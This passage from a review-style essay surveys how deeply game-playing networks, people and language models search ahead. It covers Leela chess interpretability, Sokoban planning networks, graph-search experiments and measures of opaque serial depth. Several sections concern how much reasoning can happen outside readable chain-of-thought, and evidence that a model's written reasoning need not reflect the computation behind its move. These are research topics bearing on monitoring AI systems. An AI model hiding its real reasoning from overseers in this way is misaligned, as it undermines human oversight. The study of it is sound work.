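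Training takes far more computation than searching for a move, so even at a rate that favors training, extra training saves computation overall only after many moves. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fits curves to Jones's results, gives a figure of about 4 million arithmetic operations for searching one position with one of his small networks. Suppose such a network took 10^15 operations to train and searches 150 positions per move. Ten times the training takes another 9 × 10^15 operations and cuts the search to 10 positions, which saves about 580 million operations per move. The savings equal the extra training computation after roughly 16 million moves.

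Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, and he was surprised that one could be traded for the other at a steady rate. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet. This is the difference between direct and amortized optimization, and his results are a rare measurement of it in a real system.

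AlphaZero's network, like Leela's, learns to imitate tree search, and most of its training compute goes into playing games with that search. In similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) omits the compute used to adjust the weights from its totals, because generating the games takes so much more. Jones's figure therefore largely measures how much compute it takes to replace search during play with the stored results of earlier search.

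Jones also found that, when play is better than random but not yet perfect, a Hex player with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two-thirds of the time. A toy model gives the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two times out of three. The model is equivalent to best-of-*n* with a perfect evaluator. In it, ten times the computation gives odds of ten to one, or exactly 400 Elo points. Jones measured about 500 in Hex, so the match is rough, and he acknowledges that it may be a coincidence.

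He looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might show that a network had hit on some key insight, but found none. Strength changed smoothly with computation and board size, although he adds that this may hold only for games as simple as Hex.

### Tasks that need little lookahead

Board games may exaggerate the value of search. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested search on eight tasks, including two Atari games, control of three simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. It used MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that isn't given the rules and learns to predict the results of its actions. In this respect MuZero is closer than AlphaZero to internal search, since a network that searched in a forward pass would also have to rely on learned predictions.

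On a scale where random play scores 0% and the full MuZero system scores 100%, a version that looked one step ahead when learning and used no search to choose its actions reached a median of 47%. Deeper search during training, both to choose actions and to give the network better moves to imitate, raised the median to 90%. Using search to choose actions after training added only the remaining 10 points. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, benefited strongly from it.

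Search depth mattered even less than whether search was used at all. Hamrick and colleagues limited search depth during training to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or set no limit, while keeping the number of simulations the same. They tested the trained networks without search. In most tasks the limit made little difference, and two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. In Minipacman, a small version of Pac-Man, deeper search gave worse results.

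Larger searches at decision time didn't help much either. With up to 625 simulations, far more than most of the systems had used in training, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the normal system's. Errors in MuZero's learned predictions may have built up over longer sequences of actions, but they don't fully explain the result, because the median gain was only about two points even when the search used the real simulator.

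MuZero's tree search mostly follows moves to which its network assigns high probability. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced it with a breadth-first search, which tries every action, performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator rather than MuZero's learned model. Sokoban has five actions, so five evaluations are enough to compare them all one step ahead. Yet choosing the action with the highest estimated value was much worse than following the network's first suggestion, probably because the evaluator was trained on positions reached by sensible play and was least reliable for the unusual moves that a wide search includes.

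The networks of Ruoss and colleagues performed well with the same kind of search, probably because their training data included Stockfish's scores for bad moves as well as good ones. Whether a broader search helps depends on whether the heuristic stays accurate for the options it adds, and an average measure of heuristic quality can miss errors on those options.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test environments, including some that seem to require foresight, don't test planning much. A high score in such an environment is poor evidence of strong search.

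### Inferring depth from people's moves

Psychologists can't set how deeply a person searches, but they can estimate it by finding the search depth that best accounts for the person's moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) did this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* for four-in-a-row, played on a 4-by-9 board. Players may put a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 10^16 possible unfinished positions, and few people have played it before.

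The model of a player uses a heuristic that counts patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row, and multiplies each count by a weight. From the current position, it evaluates the result of each possible move and discards the moves that look too poor. It repeats this many times, each time starting from the end of the sequence of moves that currently looks best. To reproduce human mistakes, the model adds random noise to the evaluations and leaves out some patterns at random.

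For each person, the researchers fitted the weights of the patterns, the rate of overlooking them, the size of the search tree, the threshold for discarding moves and the amount of noise. The fitted model predicted 41% of the moves not used for fitting. A typical fitted player expanded the tree 636 times, according to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, which reuses these values for its expert model.

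To compare players, van Opheusden and colleagues turned the fitted parameters into a few summary measures. Planning depth is the length of the line of play that the model considers best for both sides, so it depends on both tree size and pruning. Heuristic quality is the correlation between the heuristic's values and the true values of positions. They used the rate of overlooked patterns as a measure of attention. The table shows how these measures changed with practice in the laboratory, with a longer time limit per move, and among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games.

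| | Five practice sessions | 20 seconds instead of 5 | 100 games on the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Up 90 Elo points | No detectable change | Up |
| Planning depth | Up | Up | Up |
| Overlooked patterns | Down | Up | Down |
| Heuristic quality | Slightly down | No detectable change | Up |

Of the 90 points gained in the laboratory, the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, while the heuristic lowered players' strength by about 7 points. The app's users started with poorer heuristics than the laboratory players, which may be why their heuristics had room to improve.

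The time limits were a test of whether fitted depth measures real computation. If it does, people with more time should appear to plan further, and they did, but they didn't play better. In the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which would explain why the extra depth didn't help. So greater depth doesn't guarantee a stronger search, even in the same group of people playing the same game.

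The absolute depths are less certain than the trends. The best fits gave depths of 4 to 6 moves, more than players reported or earlier studies had found. The model stops at random times, so it often keeps searching after its choice is settled. A version that stops once further search is unlikely to change the decision gives lower depths, though they still increase with expertise. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, which measures depth by how many targets a person has to plan for in a maze-like puzzle, notes that planning depth has no unique definition.

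### When a heuristic looks like depth

A better heuristic can produce the same moves as a deeper search. Suppose the opponent has three pieces in a line with an open square at the end. A player who looks two plies ahead sees that any move except blocking that square loses. Another player looks only one ply ahead, but its heuristic heavily penalizes leaving such a line open. Both block the square, so we can't tell them apart by their moves in positions of this kind.

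In simulations, van Opheusden and colleagues' fitting method could separate depth from the weights of the patterns in the model, but it can't separate depth from patterns that the model leaves out. If experts learn a pattern that nobody included, the fit may explain their better moves as deeper planning. The researchers accept that they can't rule this out in theory, but the link between expertise and depth held when they tried other versions of the model. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* addresses the problem of missing patterns differently, by training networks on a very large set of human games to estimate how predictable people's moves are at all.

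The model's search in a position also helped predict how long the person would think (a correlation of 0.35) and which squares they would look at (0.54). This is fairly good evidence that people search in roughly this way. Tree search has since become the main framework for modeling human planning, according to a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*.

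Psychologists have long argued over whether expertise comes mainly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to that debate. The two abilities may work together. Experts in the study were better at reconstructing from memory the patterns that the model's heuristic uses. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that better recognition lets experts evaluate more positions per second, and so search deeper in the same time.

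A single forward pass takes the same number of steps in every position and has no equivalent of thinking time or eye movements. An outside observer of a chess network sees only the moves, so they still can't distinguish between the two players who block the open line.

### The same game played by language models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their thoughts before answering, so researchers can study that text as well as the models' moves. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against one another. The complete reasoning was available for 14 of them, and another model converted each reasoning text into a tree of the moves considered.

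The deepest line in each tree averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 plies, depending on the model. This is well below the 4 to 6 plies fitted to people, but the comparison is weak because Chen and colleagues read the models' depths from text, while van Opheusden and colleagues inferred the human depths from moves. A person who wrote down every move they considered might also appear to search only two plies deep.

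Models with larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B played at both medium and high reasoning effort, and with the same weights it produced larger trees and won more games at high effort. This is good evidence that more deliberation helps, though some of the extra text may not have been search. Across models, breadth predicted the win rate, and adding depth did not improve the prediction. There were few models, and depth and breadth rose together, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of depth.

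Chen and colleagues then adapted the model of human play to test whether the written search determined the move. One version carried values back from the ends of the tree by minimax. Another, which they call myopic, evaluated only the position after each candidate move. The myopic version predicted every language model's moves better. When exactly one version predicted a move correctly, it was the myopic version 1,236 times and the minimax version 512 times. In human play, tree search had been the better predictor.

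The researchers also deleted parts of three models' written reasoning and let each model choose again. Removing the whole discussion of the chosen move changed the decision in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns for the three models. When the researchers restored only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the decision changed in less than 5% of turns. Restoring the deeper lines as well made almost no further difference, so the lookahead the models wrote out had little influence on their moves.

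This is stronger evidence than a fitted depth alone, but it concerns only the written search. When a model reads a paragraph about a candidate move, it may still look ahead within its layers. The heuristic in the fitted model also includes threats, and the language models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats won more often. They may have been using a good shallow rule, or the extra weight may have come from a short search that they did not write out.

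The search a model writes out may not describe the right board. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives two examples from a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a game with noughts and crosses. In one, the model counted two noughts and one empty square on a board that had one nought and six empty squares, yet it chose an optimal move. In the other, it planned for its opponent to reply on a square that already held a cross. That move also counted as optimal, but under the usual rules of tic-tac-toe the position was lost whichever of the two free squares the model took, so only the first example shows a good move alongside a false description. That example is enough to show that the text need not record the computation behind the move, and the paper relies on measurements of the model's internal states to determine what that computation was.

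## Depth and breadth of search found inside game-playing networks

Since a network's moves don't reveal whether it looked ahead, researchers examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes from the previous layer's output. In networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, they have found information about future moves in these numbers. They can estimate how far ahead those moves are and, less reliably, how many lines of play the network considers.

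### Probing, patching and ablation

Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, the rook move should appear in its activations before anyone has moved.

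Probing tests whether a network's activations contain a piece of information, such as where the third move will land. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that information from the activations. If the probe is accurate, the information is there in a form that is easy to extract. However, the probe may be computing the answer itself, so researchers also train one on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the two probes' accuracy. Even a large difference doesn't prove that the network uses the information to choose a move.

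Activation patching tests whether a network's choice of move depends on information stored at a particular place. The network processes the puzzle, then a slightly altered board on which the knight move no longer works. Researchers then repeat the first run but insert the activations from the second run at one square in one layer. If the network becomes less confident in the knight move, its choice depended on something stored there. A small effect is less conclusive, because the same information may be stored in several places. The result also depends on how the board was altered, because patching can reveal only information that differs between the two boards.

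Ablation removes a component of a network, usually by setting it to zero. The component can be as small as a single connection between two squares. Removing it can also cause damage unrelated to look-ahead, so researchers need to compare the effect with what happens when they remove other parts.

### The third move

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to judge without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They kept a puzzle only if a small network with 390,000 weights gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of no more than 10%, while Leela's network, with 109 million weights, gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles passed, so the results describe difficult, forced positions that Leela's network gets right, not ordinary play.

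The researchers altered a board for patching by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They looked for changes that ruined the winning move in Leela's evaluation but barely affected the small network's output, so that the test would target whatever the small network lacked.

They measured effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the 61 other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect of 0.55. The altered square mattered most in earlier layers, and the first move's landing square mattered most in the last layers.

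This pattern suggests that information travels from the third move's square to the first move's, and ablation revealed one of the routes. Attention heads move information between squares. Each head has a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, and the whole network has about 1.5 million such weights. In a head called L12H12, Jenner and colleagues set the weight connecting the third move's square to the first move's to zero. This lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

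Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. When the third move was a rook move, for instance, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed. Across the three piece types they studied, this kind of blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. The network therefore seems to work out what a piece would do after the third move, rather than just storing the move.

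A probe given the first move identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights. All these effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The filtering favored sacrifices, which raised the share of puzzles where the two squares were the same from 47% to 83%. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines of play, so they call their finding look-ahead rather than search.

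### Up to seven moves, and at least two lines

Cruz extended the tests to longer puzzles, including about 2,200 with seven moves. This counts both players' moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move they did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, which suggests that seven moves is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

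The fifth move mattered a lot in some puzzles and hardly at all in others. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found a fairly regular pattern. A future move had the strongest effect when the opponent had just captured the piece the player moved and the player then moved to a different square, and the weakest when the player recaptured. The same order held for the third and fifth moves and partly for the seventh, so the network probably uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances ahead. The head L12H12 mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, and the head L12H17 mattered more in those that don't.

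Probes could find the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, in the activations, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant effect of its own. The network may use this information in a way that patching does not detect, or it may not use it for the decision at all.

To test for breadth, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where the network assigns at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and at least 70% to how each line continues. Further conditions to keep the two lines separate left only about 600 puzzles. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. A player comparing two plans would react the same way, because spoiling the end of one makes the other more attractive.

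This is moderately good evidence that the network considers both lines. The effects were small and varied by puzzle type, and one group had only 36 puzzles. The probabilities of all moves must also sum to one, so anything that lowers the probability of one move raises the total for the rest. Each first move seems to depend on its own continuation, but the network may compare the moves only through the final ranking that every such network produces, though that could be enough for a simple search.

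Together, these experiments give a rough measure of search depth and breadth. If disrupting a future move changes the network's choice, the choice depends on that move. Depth is how far ahead the furthest such move is, and breadth is the number of separate lines that affect the choice in this way. By this measure, Leela's network looks up to seven moves ahead in favorable positions and considers at least two lines.

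The measured depth is not exact, because the effects fade gradually and the figure depends on how faint an effect one counts. Researchers also need to know a line in advance to know which squares to examine, so they would miss a search along any other line. Cruz's design could not have detected a third line. A full search seven moves deep, with 35 options at each move, covers about 64 billion final positions, and these results do not suggest anything close to that breadth. Most of the puzzles have forced lines, where following one line is enough.

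Cruz also acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching could explain the results. A network might have learned to associate a certain kind of position with a knight on g6 and a rook on h4, and recall the whole sequence without working out its consequences. The piece-movement heads are some evidence against this for the third move, but there is much less evidence against it for the seventh.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

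Sandmann and colleagues asked what the same network would play if it stopped early. They took the activations after a given layer, skipped the later layers, and used the network's normal output stage to turn them into a move. They then ran a tournament among the resulting players.

| Layers used | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

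Strength rises quickly in the early layers, slowly in the middle ones, and very quickly near the end, with the last layer alone adding almost 600 points. But in some positions an earlier layer picks the right move and the full network plays a different one. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves and another 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, which make up 27% of the combined total. They confirmed that forgetting also occurs in other Leela networks, but studied its causes in only one network.

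The forgotten solutions are mostly aggressive. About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half end in checkmate. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head, the part of the network that estimates who is winning, rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. In those puzzles, looking one move ahead with the value head would have been enough to choose the right move over the one the network played.

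The earlier layers might have found these moves by luck or by simple rules, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching again showed that the third move's square was unusually important. Probes identified that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, the key weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than the other 4,095 weights combined.

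They also looked at the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Removing that one weight moved the right move out of first place in 29.9% of them. Look-ahead therefore contributed to many of the discarded solutions, but this test can't show how much other routes or simple rules contributed to the rest.

To find out why the network abandons correct moves it found in earlier layers, the researchers used terms from an older version of Stockfish to measure which features of a position each layer's preferred moves improve. Early and middle layers favor threats against the opponent, while later ones give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still preferred the right move until the last step of the last layer.

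The researchers then tested this explanation by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's activations. They calculated these numbers to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added them just before the last layer. They chose the steering strength using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, then applied the steering to forgotten puzzles outside that set. The network solved 71.7% of these forgotten puzzles.

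On the general set, steering made the network solve 519 puzzles it had failed and fail 129 it had solved. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than recover solutions the network had found and discarded. It makes the network bolder, and bold moves often solve chess puzzles, so some of the 71.7% may have little to do with discarded look-ahead. However, when the researchers steered from an early layer, about three quarters of the improvement on recovered puzzles arose in the last layer. This fits their view that steering mainly stops the last layer from overriding the solution.

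A network can search deeply without the search having much influence on its output. A driver who works out that the South route is fastest but takes the Middle route out of habit has looked two steps ahead and gained nothing from it. Similarly, a network can follow a line of play accurately and then give it too little weight to affect the move. Anyone judging such a network by its moves alone would underestimate how well it can search, and looking only at its activations would lead them to overestimate how strongly search guides its behavior. The influence can also change while the search stays the same, since a small change late in the network, from steering or further training, could make it act on calculations it already performs.

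### What external search recovers

In an appendix, Sandmann and colleagues restored Leela's tree search and compared the normal engine with one whose move suggestions came from the network without its last layer. Both engines used the full network's value head. The table shows how often each engine played the first move of the solution.

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
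| Forgotten puzzles, full network | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten puzzles, last layer skipped | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved puzzles, last layer skipped | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The first row shows zero by definition, because with one position the engine plays the network's own choice. Searching eight positions is enough to recover more than half of the forgotten solutions. The value head usually identifies the right move once the search reaches it.

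On forgotten puzzles, the full network needs very roughly two to four times as many positions (estimated by interpolation) to match the version without the last layer. On solved puzzles the last layer helps, but its advantage nearly disappears after 32 positions.

To check whether training had rewarded the wrong moves, the researchers ran the forgotten puzzles through the tree search that the network learns to imitate. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so the network would have been trained to play the solution if these positions had come up in training. More likely, a preference for safety is useful in ordinary games, and the network carries it over to rare positions where it is a mistake.

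### How plans form in Sokoban

Leela's look-ahead could be a compressed imitation of tree search, but the best-studied Sokoban networks were trained without a search to imitate. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learn by trial and error on levels with four boxes. They have three layers, which run three times for every step in the game, and their activations carry over from one step to the next. Each run through the layers is called a tick.

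In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square, if it ever did. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square, but it did far better than a probe given the square's visible contents. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

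The researchers could also watch the paths form as chains of arrows that grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often for several boxes at once. Growing a path from both ends roughly halves the number of consecutive steps needed to complete it. In one level, the network's first plan was to push a box through a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from the squares it needed to reach. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that worked.

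These networks benefit from extra time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave the network 15 more ticks, the decoded plan better predicted the agent's later actions. In snapshots from early in training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once its plans could be decoded well with probes.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how far ahead such plans reach. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Waiting six steps increased the success rate by 4.7%, and the plan became longer and more accurate during the wait. In the levels that the network solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it. Waiting more than 16 steps slightly reduced the success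 rate.

The network also learned to gain time for planning. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles, the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar times in other levels. Making the agent wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles, which is good evidence that the extra computation serves a purpose.

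To test whether the plans control behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and altered the activations to favor the long one. In the last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own path and 80.6% for a box's path, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random alterations of similar size. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult standard levels and changed only one square at a time. On average, they redirected a box in 49.3% of cases but the agent in only 7.1%. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, which is the kind of recovery from disturbance that Flint's criteria require.

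### From plan to mechanism

A search has to compare alternatives, but a plan can be formed without doing so. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare alternatives. They had found no competing plans held at the same time and no stored value for each plan. The benefit of waiting also didn't depend on how many positions an A* search would need to examine.

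Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' next paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), traced how the network builds a plan. The network stores 96 channels, which are grids of activations covering the board. In 59 of them, the "path channels", a high value on a square means roughly that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%.

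The path channels also gave better control than the earlier probes, especially over the agent's own moves, which the researchers could change in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the probes. The probes had relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan, which shows that an accurate probe can identify the wrong part of a network.

A plan begins when the network activates path channels on squares near the boxes and targets. Groups of weights then copy the activation from each square to the next, extending the path in a straight line. Weaker connections extend the path around corners, so it tends to go straight until something blocks it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, and the same weights carry these back along the path. This in effect backtracks, erasing the last few steps so that another route can replace them. Where two directions compete on a square,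 each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers demonstrated this competition in a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, but within two game steps the slightly stronger one had erased the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. So the network can represent at least two alternatives for one box and choose between them, which the 2024 study had failed to find. However, it compares them by strength of activation, not by an estimate of total reward. A shorter route usually wins because its chain of activations connects the box and the target sooner.

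Knowing the mechanism also let researchers change the depth of the search. In the 2024 study, they had adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on simple but long zigzag levels. It solved levels up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 onward, however long it waited. In the later work, they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable, and the network solved a 40 by 40 level. This comes close to setting the depth of an internal search by hand, as Thompson did with Belle, though it's a single demonstration.

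The explanation is still incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation. Most of the analysis concerns one trained network, although the main features also appeared in four others.

The 50-step depth isn't directly comparable to Leela's seven moves. Sokoban has no opponent, many of the steps are walking or pushing a box straight ahead, and the Sokoban network can extend a plan over many steps of the game. Leela's network starts again in every position and has only 15 layers to reach a decision.

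Taufeeque and colleagues regard the Sokoban network as a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment. The evidence for search is strong, since the network builds alternative paths, prunes those that fail and selects among the rest. It's less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective, which a mesa-optimizer must also do. The best candidate is the activation strength in the path channels, which targets raise and obstacles lower. Training penalized every step, but these activations don't measure the length of a plan. The network prefers short routes because of how its paths grow, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

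## How far ahead and how widely language models plan

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model may look ahead inside its layers before it writes the next token, as Leela's network does before it outputs a move, or it may write out its search. The number of layers limits how many consecutive steps the model can take before it writes a token, but not how many it can take in total.

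### The steps behind one token

A transformer's layers process all the tokens of a text in parallel. At each token, a layer can use what the layer below computed at that token and, through attention, at every earlier token. Information can therefore move to higher layers and later tokens, but never back to lower layers. In a model with 100 layers, a chain of computation that stays in the activations passes through at most 100 layers, however long the text is.

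Writing a token lifts this limit because the token carries the top layer's result back to the bottom layer, where another 100 layers can build on it. Over 1,000 written tokens, the longest possible chain grows from 100 layers to about 100,000.

Counting layers is crude, since one layer may do much more than another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead count elementary operations to measure opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that doesn't pass through anything readable, such as a written token. They break every layer into operations on at most two numbers, so adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten steps (first in pairs, then pairs of sums, and so on). Their upper bound is 4,490 steps per token for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights and 11,662, about 2.6 times as many,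 for the version with 27 billion.

Some planning problems seem to need many consecutive steps, no matter how much a machine does in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning when actions have random results. If widely believed conjectures hold, no low-depth circuit can solve that problem in general.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, apply a similar measure to models with public weights and find that the measured depth has grown slowly over recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

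Other designs could raise the limit a great deal. DiffusionGemma drafts a passage and then revises it in up to 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its limit at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model if nobody can interpret the intermediate drafts, and at only 1.1 times if the drafts are readable. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the first figure to about a third. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) presents a model that reasons by passing hidden states forward instead of tokens and can decode them into text for inspection.

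### Searching a graph in a few layers

A transformer can search more steps ahead than its number of layers might suggest. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on puzzles. Each puzzle has a start, a goal and a list of one-way connections between numbered points, and the model has to name the next point on a path to the goal. They measured a puzzle's difficulty by its lookahead, the number of steps from the start that a search must cover to determine which way is right.

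The trained models searched from every point at once rather than following one path at a time. For each point, they kept a set of the points reachable from it, and each layer merged sets. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer adds point 5 to the set for point 1. A set's reach can double in each layer, so six layers could in theory search 2^6 = 64 steps ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can handle distances up to 3^*L*, which is 729 for six layers.

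This search is enormously broad but easy. Each point is either connected to the goal or not, so the model needs no evaluation heuristic, and it has no opponent whose replies it must consider.

Whether a model learned the method depended heavily on its training puzzles. Long lookaheads are exponentially rare in ordinary random graphs, and a model trained on such graphs did poorly even at lookaheads it had seen, such as five. A six-layer model trained on an even mix of lookaheads up to 20, in graphs of up to 41 points, was nearly perfect. When trained only on lookaheads up to 12, it could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Ye and colleagues similarly found that a model learns the general method from graphs small enough for its layers to handle, but learns a crude rule based on how many connections each point has from graphs beyond its capacity.

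Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of 31 points, they also tried models of widely varying size and found no clear relation between model size and the amount of training needed. When models could write intermediate steps, three layers were enough to carry out a depth-first search, which follows a path to a dead end and then backs up, for every graph size they tried. But these models also struggled as graphs grew, and larger ones took more computation to train without learning more easily.

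All these models were tiny compared with commercial language models, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might acquire the ability. Tests on commercial models have had mixed results.

### How deep a plan training can discover

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested models on star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a center, in *The Depth Ceiling* (2026). Each model saw the graph's connections in shuffled order and the end point of one branch, and had to name the first point on that branch without writing anything else. They trained each model on branches of a single length and rewarded only the right answer. The table gives the longest branches on which each model did better than guessing.

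| Model | Branch length |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, given further training on the task | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, given further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples in the prompt | 7 |

To pass, a model only had to do detectably better than chance with one of the five branch counts tested, so GPT-5.4 may not solve seven-step problems reliably.

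Scale helped more with breadth than with depth. Qwen 2.5-7B performed perfectly with ten branches of length three, where the small transformer failed completely. But Qwen failed at length four, regardless of the number of branches.

The number of layers can't explain a limit of three steps, since eight layers of merging could handle many more. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help either. Training seems to stall because it gives no credit for a method that gets only some of the steps right. Once a model has a working method, it can extend it. Models trained on branches of up to five steps could solve some eight-step problems, while models trained on six, seven or eight steps from the start never did better than guessing. Saparov and colleagues' models had short puzzles to start from, which may be why they got much further. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the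 route backward from the target, they learned to solve 20-step problems in 20 training updates.

Star graphs test search depth and almost no breadth. Only one route leads from the target back to the center, so a search that starts at the target never has to choose between branches. The small transformer's attention suggests that it works backward along this route. Its three steps therefore show how long a chain it can follow, and a search that had to compare alternatives at every step might not get that far.

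Xu and colleagues think the limit is unlikely to disappear suddenly in stronger models. But GPT-5.4 reached seven steps without any training on the task, two more than the trained GPT-4o. Seven is a lower bound for GPT-5.4 because the researchers couldn't train it further, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

### Information about later steps and unused paths

A graph puzzle can show whether a model finds a path, but not whether it also considered another. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues looked for signs of alternative paths in the activations of models solving path-finding problems. They trained these models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small, an early language model.

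Raw activations are too numerous and too detailed to compare directly. The researchers therefore trained a second network to summarize a large block of activations as one code from a fixed list, chosen so that a decoder could roughly rebuild the activations from the code. They then measured how much two codes, *A* and *B*, reveal about each other. This quantity, called mutual information, is

*I*(*A*; *B*) = the sum over all pairs of codes of *p*(*a*, *b*) × log[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))].

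If there are four equally common codes for *A*, and each always occurs with its own code for *B*, then knowing one code is enough to identify the other, and the two share 2 bits of information. They share none if the codes occur together only as often as chance predicts.

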